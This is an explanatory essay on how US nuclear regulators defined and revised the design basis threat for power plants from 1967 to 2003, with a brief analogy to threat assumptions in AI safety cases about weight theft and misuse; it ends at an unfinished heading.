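# Design basis threat revisions in nuclear security and what they show about updating AI threat assumptions

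## What a design basis threat is and how it can make an unchanged facility inadequate

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to withstand. Engineers use the phrase "design basis" for the earthquake or flood that a structure has to survive, and a DBT applies the same idea to a group of armed saboteurs. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors, sets the DBT and revises it when it judges that the threat has changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance on DBTs for other governments.

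Inspectors judge a plant's protection against this assumed attacker, because they can't tell whether security is adequate without assuming a particular threat. A change in either the plant or the assumption can therefore change the verdict. If the NRC adds a few men or a faster cutting tool to the assumed attack, a plant that had passed can fail with the same walls, cameras and guards, unless it has enough margin. After the NRC toughened the DBT in April 2003, it gave the owners of all US plants eighteen months to write and carry out new security plans, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. A new requirement that a regulator imposes on an already licensed facility is called a backfit.

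### The assumed attacker

The NRC describes the DBT as a general account of the attributes of people who might attack a licensed facility. Each attribute, such as the number of attackers or the size of their vehicle bomb, is called an adversary characteristic. The public version is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations. It describes attackers who are well trained, have military skills, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to target. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may use vehicles on land or water. They may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances. An insider helps them and may only pass on information, or may disable alarms, open doors and join the fight. The rule also covers an insider threat separate from this attack, a vehicle bomb on land, a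 bomb on a boat, and a cyberattack.

The public version doesn't give any quantities, such as the number of attackers or the weight of explosive. The NRC gives those figures to licensees, the companies licensed to run the facilities, as safeguards information, which is security detail that is unclassified but legally protected from disclosure. An outsider can therefore learn what kind of attack a plant must defeat, but not how large an attack.

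The DBT covers radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of material that could go into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines radiological sabotage as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Power plants have to guard against sabotage. Two fuel factories, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, also have to guard against theft because they handle what the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* calls a formula quantity. The formula adds the grams of uranium-235 (in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent) to 2.5 times the combined grams of uranium-233 and plutonium, and the threshold is 5,000. Five kilograms of such uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium would reach it.

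A DBT is the attack that a plant must withstand. It reflects the NRC's view of what plants must be ready for to give the public "adequate protection", the level of safety and security that US law requires of every licensed nuclear facility. According to GAO, it does not represent the largest or most capable attack that terrorists could mount. To set the DBT, NRC staff first make a threat assessment, which uses intelligence and other information to evaluate who might attack, why and with what capability. The commissioners then decide how much of that threat a private guard force should have to face. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* also puts the assessment first.

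The NRC excludes some attacks from the DBT because it considers defending against them someone else's responsibility. Under the enemy of the United States rule, which dates from 1967, licensees need not defend against attacks by a foreign government or another enemy of the country. The DBT also excludes attacks from the air, which the NRC considers more than a private guard force can reasonably handle. Neither exclusion means that the NRC has found such attacks will not happen. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics of the NRC have long argued that the DBT should instead follow the worst threat that the intelligence agencies find credible, and a plant's success against the existing DBT does not address that objection.

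### How a plant shows that it meets the threat

A licensee must have an NRC-approved security plan before it can operate a reactor. The plan describes the site's layout, the minimum number of officers who defend the most important areas, and their strategy for each kind of attack in the DBT. A US site has three zones: an outer buffer that the owner controls, a fenced "protected area" that only some employees and monitored visitors may enter, and, inside that, a "vital area" with further barriers.

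Guards have to protect target sets. A target set is the smallest group of equipment whose loss would let attackers cause a release of radiation. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, also includes operators' actions in the set, and ties the definition to serious damage to the reactor core or the loss of cooling water from the pool that holds used fuel. If either of two pumps can keep a core cool, the target set is both pumps. The guards can lose one pump and still keep the core cool, so they don't have to hold the entire plant, but they do need to know which combinations of equipment and actions matter.

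The list of target sets can itself depend on the DBT. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal issued in June 2026, would let licensees work from "achievable" target sets. A target set would be achievable if the DBT attackers could destroy it and its loss would lead irreversibly to radiation doses above set limits, with no way for the plant to prevent the release once the attack was over. A licensee that could show it had no such target set, without relying on guards, alarms or operator actions, would be exempt from most of the main security rule for reactors. The DBT would therefore determine whether a plant needs an armed defence, as well as how strong that defence must be. A later revision that gave the attackers heavier explosives could create an achievable target set at a plant that had none, and the plant would then lose its exemption.

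Routine baseline inspections are one of the two main ways the NRC checks plants. Inspectors look at whether alarms work, whether guards have had their training, who can get through the gates, and whether the site matches its approved plan. Across all 162 of its security inspections in 2025, the NRC made 64 findings, nearly all in the lowest grade of seriousness. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

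A force-on-force exercise is a mock attack on a plant by a trained team. Each plant goes through an inspection of this kind every three years. A 2026 paper by NRC staff describes the sequence:

- In the first week on site, inspectors tour the plant, study its written strategy and play through attacks on a model or map. From this they design scenarios aimed at the weak points they think they have found, and hand them to the mock attackers.
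- Over the next two weeks the attackers plan and rehearse. The licensee prepares the simulations and may object to any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or beyond the DBT.
- In the last week the attack takes place, with laser equipment and weapons that fire blanks. One set of guards fights the exercise while another protects the real plant.

Advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command help the inspectors. The plant knows in advance that the exercise is coming because two full guard forces have to be on site. GAO notes that the exercise does not directly test the local police or other outside help. In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Safford (2026), told the staff that once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to move to observing a single exercise that the licensee conducts itself.

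An exercise is generally "effective" if the guards prevent the attackers from destroying the whole target set. It is "marginal" if the guards do this but lose part of the set before they stop the attackers, and "ineffective" if the attackers destroy every component. Of the 33 exercises that the NRC ran in 2025, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), a long-standing critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC counted between zero and two ineffective exercises a year from 2018 to 2025, which is roughly in line with Lyman's estimate, although two of those years had no failures.

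Thirty successes out of 33 is a good record, but the mock attackers may use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics in the DBT, and the licensee can object to a scenario that goes further. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* claims only that exercises and training should prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to the DBT". If the NRC raised the DBT, the 2025 results would still be true, but they would describe performance against a weaker attacker than the one plants then had to defeat. One way to learn whether a plant could defeat a stronger attacker is to test it against one. GAO reports that in about 2006 the commissioners approved exercises with attackers stronger than the DBT, for licensees that had clearly won their first two mock attacks and volunteered for a harder one.

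### Detection, delay and response

A facility's sensors and guards detect attackers, its barriers delay them, and an armed force responds. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from a course that the US government's Sandia National Laboratories runs for specialists from other countries, connects these three functions through the principle of timely detection. An alarm is useful only if the attackers still need more time to finish than the armed force needs to reach them. Delay before the first alarm does not help, because the force has not yet set out.

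At a hypothetical plant, walls and doors delay attackers for 8 minutes after the first alarm, and guards reach them in 6, with 2 minutes to spare. The NRC then learns that terrorists have a tool that cuts through the same walls and doors in 4 minutes, and adds it to the DBT. The plant has not changed, but its guards would now arrive 2 minutes too late to prevent the damage. To meet the revised DBT, the licensee must thicken the barriers, place sensors further out or station guards closer in.

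Real sensors are unreliable, so analysts use the probability of interruption, P(I), which is the chance that the guards arrive in time to stop the attack. A training presentation by Snell (2014), also of Sandia, traces one attack route to a pump at a plant where guards take 120 seconds to respond. The last column below shows an invented variation in which a better saw cuts through the inner wall in 20 seconds instead of 110.

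| Step on the route | Chance of detection | Seconds of work left when detected | Seconds left with the faster saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0.1 | 257 | 167 |
| Run across the protected area | 0.1 | 250 | 160 |
| Blow open a door | 0.6 | 205 | 115 |
| Run through the building | 0.1 | 165 | 75 |
| Saw through the inner wall | 0.7 | 105 | 75 or less |
| Run across the vital area | 0 | 50 | 50 |
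| Destroy the pump | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |

In the original version, an alarm at any of the first four steps leaves the guards more than the 120 seconds they need. The chance that all four sensors miss the attackers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.29, so P(I) is 0.71. The good sensor at the inner wall adds nothing because its alarm comes too late. Sandia calls the last useful sensor on a route the critical detection point. With the faster saw, that point moves back to the protected area, because the alarm at the door, the best of the four, now comes 5 seconds too late. That leaves two weak sensors, so P(I) falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, although only the attackers' equipment has changed.

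Guards who arrive in time must also defeat the attackers. The probability of neutralisation, P(N), is the chance that guards who have interrupted an attack will kill or capture the attackers or drive them off. It depends on numbers, weapons and arrival times. Analysts have had computer models for it since at least 1980, when the NRC obtained the one that Paulus (1988) describes in *Neutralization and System Effectiveness*. In the table that Snell uses, P(N) against seven attackers of equal capability falls from 0.9 with ten guards to 0.06 with four.

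System effectiveness, P(E), is the product of the two:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant has a P(I) of 0.95 and a P(N) of 0.90, which makes its effectiveness 0.855. The NRC then increases the number of attackers in the DBT. The larger group is no slower and no harder to detect, so P(I) stays at 0.95, but the same guards now win only 60 percent of the time. P(N) therefore falls to 0.60 and effectiveness to 0.57, and the attackers' chance of success rises from about one in seven to more than two in five. The regulator has to decide separately how much effectiveness is enough.

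Analysts would not certify a real plant with this multiplication. Sandia's course slides call it "now-discredited" to take a route's P(I), multiply it by a P(N) from a crude model of numbers, weapons and arrival times, and treat the product as the plant's effectiveness. One problem is that the two factors are not independent. In one of Snell's examples, the same ten guards have a 0.9 chance of defeating seven attackers after an early alarm but only 0.7 after a late one. In practice, analysts write out an attack minute by minute and test it with simulations and force-on-force exercises. The formula is still the standard definition of what they are trying to estimate, and it shows how each adversary characteristic affects the result. Tools and explosives shorten the delay, while extra attackers and better weapons lower the guards' odds in the fight. Inside help can weaken almost any part of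 the defense, since an insider may silence an alarm, unlock a door or mislead the guards.

A site may offer attackers hundreds of routes, and Sandia rates the whole facility by the least protected one. A revision of the DBT can therefore lower a facility's rating by adding a single attacker capability that opens up one route, such as a boat that can reach a water intake, even if every other route is as well protected as before.

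### The same dependence in AI safety

Developers of advanced AI models also assume a particular kind of attacker when they argue that a model is safe. They may present this argument as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A threat assumption is any premise about the adversary on which such an argument depends, and two matter most here. The first is about who might steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and RAND, a research institute, has sorted the possible thieves into five grades. The second is about who might misuse the model, and how much more harm they could do with its help than alone. Only the second applies to an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. Both assumptions can become outdated even if the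 model and its security stay the same. For example, if a criminal gang acquires hacking skills that a developer had expected only from a foreign intelligence service, the argument that the weights are safe from criminals fails.

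## 1967 to 2000: the first assumed adversary and the vehicle bomb revision

A decade before the NRC first defined the attackers that power plants must withstand, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), excluded attacks by enemies of the United States. Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, objected that Cuba might bomb them. The AEC told the hearing board not to consider the objection, and in September 1967 it made its existing practice of excluding such attacks a regulation. NRC officials later told GAO that the rule addressed a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant.

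The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enemy of the United States rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), is still in force. It covers any "enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

Siegel sued and lost. *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1968), the federal appeals court's opinion, sets out the AEC's reasons. The AEC argued that a civilian company could not predict how a foreign power would attack, or design a plant to withstand it. The country had always left defense against such attacks to its armed forces, so all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC thought public hearings were a bad place to discuss the rest. McGowan agreed that Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever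 a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984.

Siegel had also argued that the relevant risk was of an attack between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, rather than in 1967. McGowan took the long life of a plant as a reason to side with the AEC. He wrote that there would be no civilian nuclear industry if a company had to prove its plant safe from every foreign attack for as long as the plant operated.

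The rule depends on who the attacker is. It is easy to apply to a missile from Cuba but much harder to apply to a truck bomb, which a foreign government, a terrorist group or a local extremist could build. The words "or other person" could be used to argue that terrorists are also enemies of the United States, but GAO found that the NRC did not use the rule in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda.

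### The first design basis threat

In the mid-1970s the NRC required plants to have security but did not define the threat they faced. GAO visited six plants for *Security at Nuclear Power Plants, at Best, Inadequate* (1977) and found that protection varied from plant to plant as a result, and that possibly none of the six could withstand sabotage. In testimony a month later, *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977), GAO added that some guard forces had major shortcomings and that new regulations had come into use only that March, two and a half years after the government published them.

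The NRC had issued those requirements for power reactors on 24 February 1977. According to *Tougher security at N-plants* (1977), a report from the same day in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, plants had to hold off "several" dedicated terrorists with military training and automatic weapons, and guards could shoot to kill if necessary.

This first DBT applied only to power reactors. In March 1979 the NRC's staff proposed separate DBTs for sabotage and for theft, which the NRC could apply to any type of facility, in a paper later released under the Freedom of Information Act (Felton, 1982). The regulation still has this structure. *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc* (Nelson and Rosenbaum, 2007) quotes the regulation's central phrase, a "determined violent external assault". The attackers already had the military training, automatic weapons, explosives and inside help of today's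 version, but they had no vehicle and carried their equipment by hand. The separate insider threat was one person, who could be an employee in any position.

The NRC had no attacks on American plants to derive these attributes from. Burnett, writing from inside the agency in *Why a Design Basis Threat?* (1988), explained that plants needed security but no credible threat existed to design it against. The staff therefore invented a hypothetical attacker that would lead to the level of protection they wanted. They studied the historical record, consulted experts on terrorism, crime and security, and compared the result with later research.

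Some of that research is public. Stewart (1979), in *Generic Adversary Characteristics Summary Report*, completed in July 1978, came too late for the 1977 rule but before the 1979 revision of the text. Mullen, in *Generic Adversary Characteristics and the Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities*, explained the method. Because so few people had attacked nuclear facilities, NRC staff looked at serious crimes elsewhere that seemed comparable. They drew on more than 650 articles, books, memoranda and other sources, and on interviews, and built composite profiles of six groups:

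- terrorists
- organised or sophisticated criminals
- extremist protesters
- disoriented persons
- disgruntled employees
- miscellaneous criminals

Two of the findings raise problems for the DBT. An open armed assault, the main attack the DBT assumed, was one of the least likely methods, because even dedicated terrorists usually preferred to get inside before showing their weapons. Mullen also warned that it might be a mistake to plan a defence around a fixed number of attackers, because motivation and dedication seemed to affect success at least as much as numbers did. The first finding weakens the case for the DBT less than it seems to, because Burnett's hypothetical attacker was not a forecast. Guards who can beat a violent assault give a plant a certain level of protection whether or not that assault is likely. But if a DBT is not a forecast, it's hard to say what evidence should change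 it.

A second study, of insiders, supported the assumption of a lone saboteur somewhat better. Mullen reported that 85 percent of the comparable sabotage cases involved one insider, though there were few such cases. Conspiracy was more common in theft, where two or more insiders worked together in 30 percent of 112 cases.

Plants did not protect against the insider threat as soon as it was defined. In August 1977 lawyers at Shaw, Pittman, Potts & Trowbridge were already petitioning for a new rule on physical searches at reactors (Charnoff and Silberg, 1977, *Memorandum in Support of Proposed Rule Making*). Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) postponed pat-down searches of regular employees and a two-person rule from August to November, and in November it was still considering alternatives.

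### Why bombings abroad were not enough

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered vehicles several times before it added them to the DBT, according to *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), its notice of the final rule. In the mid-1970s it proposed barriers to keep vehicles away from vital areas, then dropped the proposal. In 1986 it acknowledged that a chain-link fence would not stop a vehicle, but decided that guards with rifles or similar weapons would arrive quickly enough to limit what intruders could do.

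Truck bombs are a different problem, because the driver doesn't need to get out and fight. During the 1980s the NRC consulted the National Security Council and other agencies about vehicle bombings in the Middle East. In June 1988 it decided to leave the DBT unchanged and to order contingency plans instead of requiring permanent protection. The NRC and the plants would use these plans if a threat arose, so they could work only if someone noticed the threat in time.

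In 1991 the NRC rejected a petition to add vehicle bombs to the design basis threat. It pointed out that the United States had suffered only one truck bombing, in 1970, that there had been no other vehicle bombings in the Western Hemisphere and none outside areas of civil unrest, and that nobody had targeted a nuclear facility with one. These were reasons to think an attack was unlikely, but they had no bearing on whether a plant could survive one.

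On 7 February 1993, a man drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and crashed through a roll-up door into the turbine area. Wells (2004) reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testimony for GAO, that it took four hours to catch him. Less than three weeks later, a van bomb equivalent to between 500 and 1,500 pounds of TNT exploded at the World Trade Center in New York.

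NRC staff learned from the intrusion that a vehicle could give attackers advantages the staff had not considered. The bombing showed that conspirators could build a large bomb inside the country from openly sold materials without anyone noticing. The NRC still saw no sign of an actual vehicle threat to nuclear plants, but its contingency plans depended on a warning that it could no longer count on.

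Foreign bombings had not persuaded the NRC to include a vehicle bomb, but once it had decided to include one, it used them to decide what kind. The Nuclear Management and Resources Council, an industry group, wanted the assumed bomb to be no larger than those attackers had already used in the United States. The NRC instead examined several hundred vehicle bombings worldwide over roughly a decade.

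### What the 1994 rule required

In June 1993 the commissioners ordered an expedited rule. According to staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the option the commissioners chose was mainly meant to stop vehicles from breaking in, with some protection against bombs as an added benefit. The final rule, published on 1 August 1994, added to the DBT a four-wheel-drive vehicle that carries attackers and their equipment towards vital areas and, as a separate attack, a four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb. The NRC sent the bomb's size and the vehicle's characteristics to licensees as safeguards information.

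Every plant had to install vehicle barriers and then check whether the barriers also kept a bomb far enough from vital equipment. Licensees had until 28 February 1995 to submit a summary of their plans and until 29 February 1996, three years after the bombing, to finish the work. The NRC had first proposed about a year for all of this. After licensees complained about procurement, winter weather and planned shutdowns, it allowed eighteen months.

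The NRC estimated the cost of installation in advance:

| Sites | Estimated cost per site |
|---|---|
| 80 to 90 percent, where a barrier near the existing boundary would be enough | $290,000 to $2,955,000 |
| The other 10 to 20 percent, which might need barriers further out | $440,000 to $3,655,000 |

The cost depended on the size of the site and the vehicle the barrier had to stop. There were about 67 sites, so even if every one had cost the maximum, the total would have been about $245 million.

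The NRC required the changes without declaring existing plants inadequate. Its backfit rule allowed this if the changes would substantially increase safety and were worth their cost. The NRC chose this route because it had found no actual vehicle threat to the industry. Plants could legally keep operating without barriers until the deadline. The NRC could also take cost into account. A licensee still had to install barriers against intruding vehicles, but it could propose a cheaper alternative to full bomb protection if it showed that the extra protection wasn't worth the money. One commenter objected that cost should play no part in enforcing adequate protection. The NRC replied, in effect, that it was not enforcing adequate protection here. A revised DBT makes an unchanged plant inadequate only if the regulator decides that protection against the new threat is part of the legal minimum.

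### The argument over evidence

Industry groups and the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, complained that the agency had not shown how much the rule would improve safety. They wanted a probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use to estimate how often accidents happen. Four members of the committee dissented and called the rule prudent.

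The NRC replied that the method works for valves and aircraft wings because engineers can observe how often they fail, but that there is no such data for terrorist attacks and made-up probabilities would mislead. It could still calculate the consequences of an attack. Its analysts assumed the bomb was in the worst possible spots inside the protected area of a real plant, and found that the contribution to core damage "could be high". The NRC left the likelihood of an attack to judgement. The critics were right that it had no number for the benefit, but requiring one would have blocked the original DBT and almost any revision to it.

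Taylor (1994), the NRC's senior staff official, explained in *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73 to Protect Against Malevolent Use* that the industry group considered barriers good business, because they protected employees and expensive equipment, but thought existing rules already protected the public. Several utilities and industry groups also argued that a vehicle bomb amounted to an attack by an enemy of the United States, and so was the government's responsibility under the 1967 rule. The NRC rejected this argument because a vehicle bombing need not involve a foreign state, and because a plant could build a barrier far more easily than it could defend against missiles. The second reason made the division of responsibility depend on what a company could practically do as well as on who was attacking.

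The rule did not make security stricter in every respect. Taylor noted that in February 1994 the commissioners had decided to let plants leave all vital area doors unlocked, which made perimeter barriers more important. *Changes to Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements* (1997) removed further measures against insiders that the NRC considered redundant, ineffective or of marginal value to safety. Other critics had wanted a much tougher DBT, with more attackers, several teams, more than one insider and boats. The staff sent the commissioners a classified paper on such questions in March 1994, but none of the critics' proposals entered the DBT before 2001.

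### Testing and review

The NRC expected to inspect most plants' barriers after they were built rather than approve them beforehand. It estimated that checking bomb protection at all the sites would take one employee about a year.

In 1991 the NRC began a separate programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations, which tested guards in mock attacks and preceded today's force-on-force exercises. Wells reported that each plant had one every eight years, until the NRC suspended them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On that schedule, a plant tested in 1992 would not have been tested again until 2000, four years after the deadline for its barriers. The NRC could revise its assumed attacker much faster than it could test every plant's guards against it.

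The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the threat far more often than it revised the DBT. Burnett described daily monitoring of events at home and abroad. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) dates the agency's formal threat reviews to 1979, and GAO reported that they took place twice a year. At that rate, there would have been more than forty by the end of 2000. They led to one revision of the DBT for power plants, although the NRC's *Safeguards Requirements for Fuel Facilities Possessing Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1988) also amended the DBT for certain fuel facilities.

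*The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, an article by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigned for tougher rules, said the DBT was 25 years old in early 2002. That ignores the vehicle bomb revision but is a fair description of the rest of the public text. The 1991 decision is stronger evidence of a problem than the single revision in more than twenty years, since the threat to American plants may have changed little in that time. The NRC had discussed vehicle bombs for years, and it declined to act largely because nobody had recently used one in the United States, so more frequent reviews would not have changed its decision.

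## 2001 to 2004: how the regulator rebuilt the assumed adversary after September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into buildings in New York and near Washington. GAO, citing the 9/11 Commission's report, noted that al Qaeda had considered nuclear power plants as targets in its original plan. The DBT then in force described attackers who arrived on foot or in a four-wheel-drive vehicle. The NRC did not replace that DBT until April 2003, and in the meantime it raised security by other means.

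### Advisories first, then orders

The NRC put every plant on its highest level of alert at once, using procedures it had written years earlier. It then sent plants threat advisories, confidential messages that passed on intelligence and recommended precautions. In its September 2004 account of the period, the NRC acknowledged that advisories were not legally binding but valued them because they reached many licensees quickly. On 6 October 2001 it advised plants to add guards and to be careful with temporary workers, hundreds of whom may enter a plant when it shuts down for refuelling. By the end of March 2003 it had issued more than sixty advisories, according to Wells.

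Inspectors checked the plants three times between October 2001 and January 2002. Inspectors based at each plant, who specialised in safety rather than security, first filled in a checklist, and regional security inspectors then made two closer examinations. They concluded that every plant had complied, but that plants had interpreted the same advice differently.

On 25 February 2002, the NRC replaced its advice with an order to all 104 plants because it wanted a consistent standard. It said that the plants' responses had been adequate so far, but that the high threat had "persisted longer than expected" (Federal Register, 2002). The order added protection without changing the DBT, and gave licensees until 31 August 2002 to complete a secret list of interim measures. The NRC said publicly that plants had already taken some of these steps voluntarily (NRC, 2002).

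In the autumn of 2002, the NRC staff gave the commissioners two threat assessments, one on vehicle bombs and one on other adversary characteristics. In January 2003 they sent a draft DBT to federal agencies, state authorities and the nuclear industry, and they revised it until April. The Committee to Bridge the Gap complained that the NRC had shut public interest groups out of this consultation. Changing the DBT required votes from three of the four commissioners then in office.

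On 29 April 2003 the NRC issued the revised DBT as an order, together with two other orders that limited guards' working hours and toughened their training.

| Date | Step | Full months since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2001 | Major advisory | 0 |
| 25 February 2002 | Order for interim measures | 5 |
| 31 August 2002 | Deadline for interim measures | 11 |
| January 2003 | Draft DBT | about 16 |
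| 29 April 2003 | Revised DBT | 19 |
| 29 April 2004 | Deadline for new security plans | 31 |
| 29 October 2004 | Deadline for putting the plans into force | 37 |

The vehicle bomb revision had taken almost exactly as long. The rule came 17 months after the World Trade Center bombing, and the deadline for barriers came 36 months after it. In 2003 the NRC issued an immediately effective order without public rulemaking, but this saved no time overall. The staff still needed more than a year to decide what attacker to assume, and licensees again got 18 months to write plans, hire people and pour concrete.

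### What protected the plants in between

In 2003, unlike in 1994, the NRC tied its revision of the DBT to adequate protection. It wrote in the Federal Register (2003) that the new DBT gave it reasonable assurance that the public would "continue to be adequately protected in the current threat environment". If adequate protection strictly meant defending against the new DBT, a plant that could not yet do so was below the legal minimum on 30 April 2003, and the NRC let it run for another eighteen months.

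The interim measures filled this gap. In its covering letter, *Issuance of Order Requiring Compliance with Revised Design Basis Threat* (2003), the NRC told licensees to keep up everything they had done since September 2001. It would consider relaxing the February 2002 order only after it approved a plant's new plans and the licensee fully carried them out. The word "continue" suggests the NRC regarded plants as adequately protected throughout, first by the old DBT plus the interim measures and later by the new DBT.

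In a December 2002 order, the NRC listed the security measures plants had already taken. They had added patrols, guards, guard posts and barriers, moved vehicle checks further from the reactor, begun working more closely with the police and the military, and tightened control over who could enter. The Federal Aviation Administration had also advised pilots to avoid the airspace over plants.

The NRC had little evidence of how well all this would work in an attack. It had suspended its annual security inspections and its mock attacks in September 2001, partly because it considered a mock attack unsafe while guards were on high alert. By December 2003 inspectors had confirmed that every plant had complied with the February 2002 order, but they had checked only that the measures were in place. The NRC also ran fifteen pilot exercises in 2003, but participation was voluntary, and Wells reported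 that only some of them tested a full DBT attack. The annual inspections resumed in early 2004, and the first exercises against the revised DBT did not begin until that November, more than three years after September 11.

After September 11, the NRC's threat assessment staff stopped their twice-yearly threat reports to the commissioners so that they could work on the DBT, and did not resume them until October 2003.

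### How the staff screened each capability

The staff did not start from a blank page. In 1999 they had begun to develop a set of criteria, the adversary characteristics screening process, to make their recommendations more predictable and consistent. The NRC collects no intelligence of its own, so the staff applied these criteria to reports from other agencies. GAO describes the sequence:

1. The staff set aside any capability that was already in the DBT, and any that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group.
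2. They asked who had shown the capability. It could be a transnational group, a group active in the United States, or one that operated only in foreign countries.
3. They asked where. The NRC reasoned that terrorists in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and move supplies than terrorists in a country with an insurgency or civil war.
4. They asked how often groups had used the capability, and how easily someone could buy it on the open or black market.
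5. They asked what kind of target the attackers had chosen, how they had used the capability and why. When Chechen rebels seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002, for example, they faced much less security than they would have at a nuclear plant.
6. Where they needed more information, they consulted the intelligence agencies. They then decided whether to recommend the capability to the commissioners, after review by the office they belonged to.

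The first step applies the "enemy of the United States" rule and excludes capabilities typical of a foreign army before anyone asks how much damage they could do or whether a terrorist group might acquire them.

Two careful analysts could judge the later steps differently. GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but stressed how much it relied on judgement. The Department of Energy, which protects government nuclear sites, drew on similar intelligence and issued its own DBT in May 2003, one month after the NRC. For facilities where the danger, as at power plants, was radiological sabotage, the department's DBT came to include several weapons that the NRC left out. The department revised its DBT in October 2004, the month in which power plants had to meet the NRC's, and again in November 2005.

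### Reasoning from thin evidence

Most terrorist attacks had happened outside the United States, and the agencies had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants. The staff therefore had to base each characteristic of the assumed adversary on events that only partly resembled an attack on a plant.

The NRC's staff based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells. They recommended a number within the range of most known cells worldwide, counting only the people who take part in the attack. They considered a larger number but decided that the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it could strike. They also concluded that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily converge on one plant. This conclusion mattered because the hijackers could be counted either as one force of nineteen or as four teams of four or five, the size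 of an ordinary cell. The Committee to Bridge the Gap cited the four teams as evidence that the old DBT was far too weak, while the NRC's staff took them as a reason not to assume that nineteen men would attack one plant.

Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the staff's number, but they pointed out how uncertain it was. Their not contradicting it is weak support, because they had so little evidence of any kind. Energy Department officials said it was hard to find any terrorist operation equivalent to a ground assault on a fixed nuclear site. Attackers presumably choose their numbers to suit the target, and bombing a train takes fewer people than fighting past armed guards. The size of past cells could therefore understate the size of a group attacking a plant. The argument about detection is stronger, because it applies to any large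 group preparing an attack inside the country.

To set the size of the vehicle bomb, the NRC staff looked at earlier bombings. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT, and one of the largest anywhere struck American military housing in Saudi Arabia in 1996. The staff reduced the size of the bomb in their draft after industry comments, but officials at the NRC and the Energy Department said most terrorist vehicle bombs had been smaller than the one in the final DBT.

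A record of past bombings can go out of date quickly. The Oklahoma City bomb exploded less than nine months after the NRC published its vehicle bomb rule, and it was more than three times as powerful as the highest estimate for the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. If the NRC had accepted the industry's proposal to assume a bomb no larger than attackers had already used in the United States, the Oklahoma City bomb would have exceeded the new DBT before plants had finished their barriers.

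The staff handled boat bombs differently. They used the intelligence they had about earlier boat bombs, but they also considered how much the boats found near plants could carry and how much damage a bomb could do to the structure through which a plant draws its cooling water. The bomb they chose was large enough to damage that structure significantly, and a larger one would have done little more. This reasoning depends less on what terrorists have already done, because it starts from what the plant could not withstand.

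NRC staff and contractors with security backgrounds used their professional experience to decide how much each attacker could carry. They weighed the speed of a lightly loaded attacker against the extra equipment a slower one could bring, and noted that a fairly small amount of explosive could do a lot of damage. Three commissioners thought the question needed more study, and the commission lowered the figure.

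The staff gave the assumed adversary commercially available equipment but left out weapons that terrorists had seldom used. They also recommended including one weapon because it had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had used it there, and another because it was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners removed both, although GAO considered the supporting intelligence analysis strong.

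The staff's design basis threat still included an active insider, who might join the attack. The commissioners agreed but added that a plant could make an active insider less likely with a human reliability programme, which includes background checks, drug and alcohol tests, psychological evaluations and a yearly review by supervisors. They told GAO that they relied partly on the NRC's long-standing assumption that such programmes work.

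Eighteen months after September 11, the staff recommended against including attackers who enter a plant by air in the design basis threat, because their review of terrorist attacks had found no significant use of this tactic against a fixed site. They relied on past use even though almost nobody had planned for the September 11 attack. The commissioners treated a different threat, an airliner crashing into a reactor, as the government's responsibility.

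### Would the screening have caught earlier surprises?

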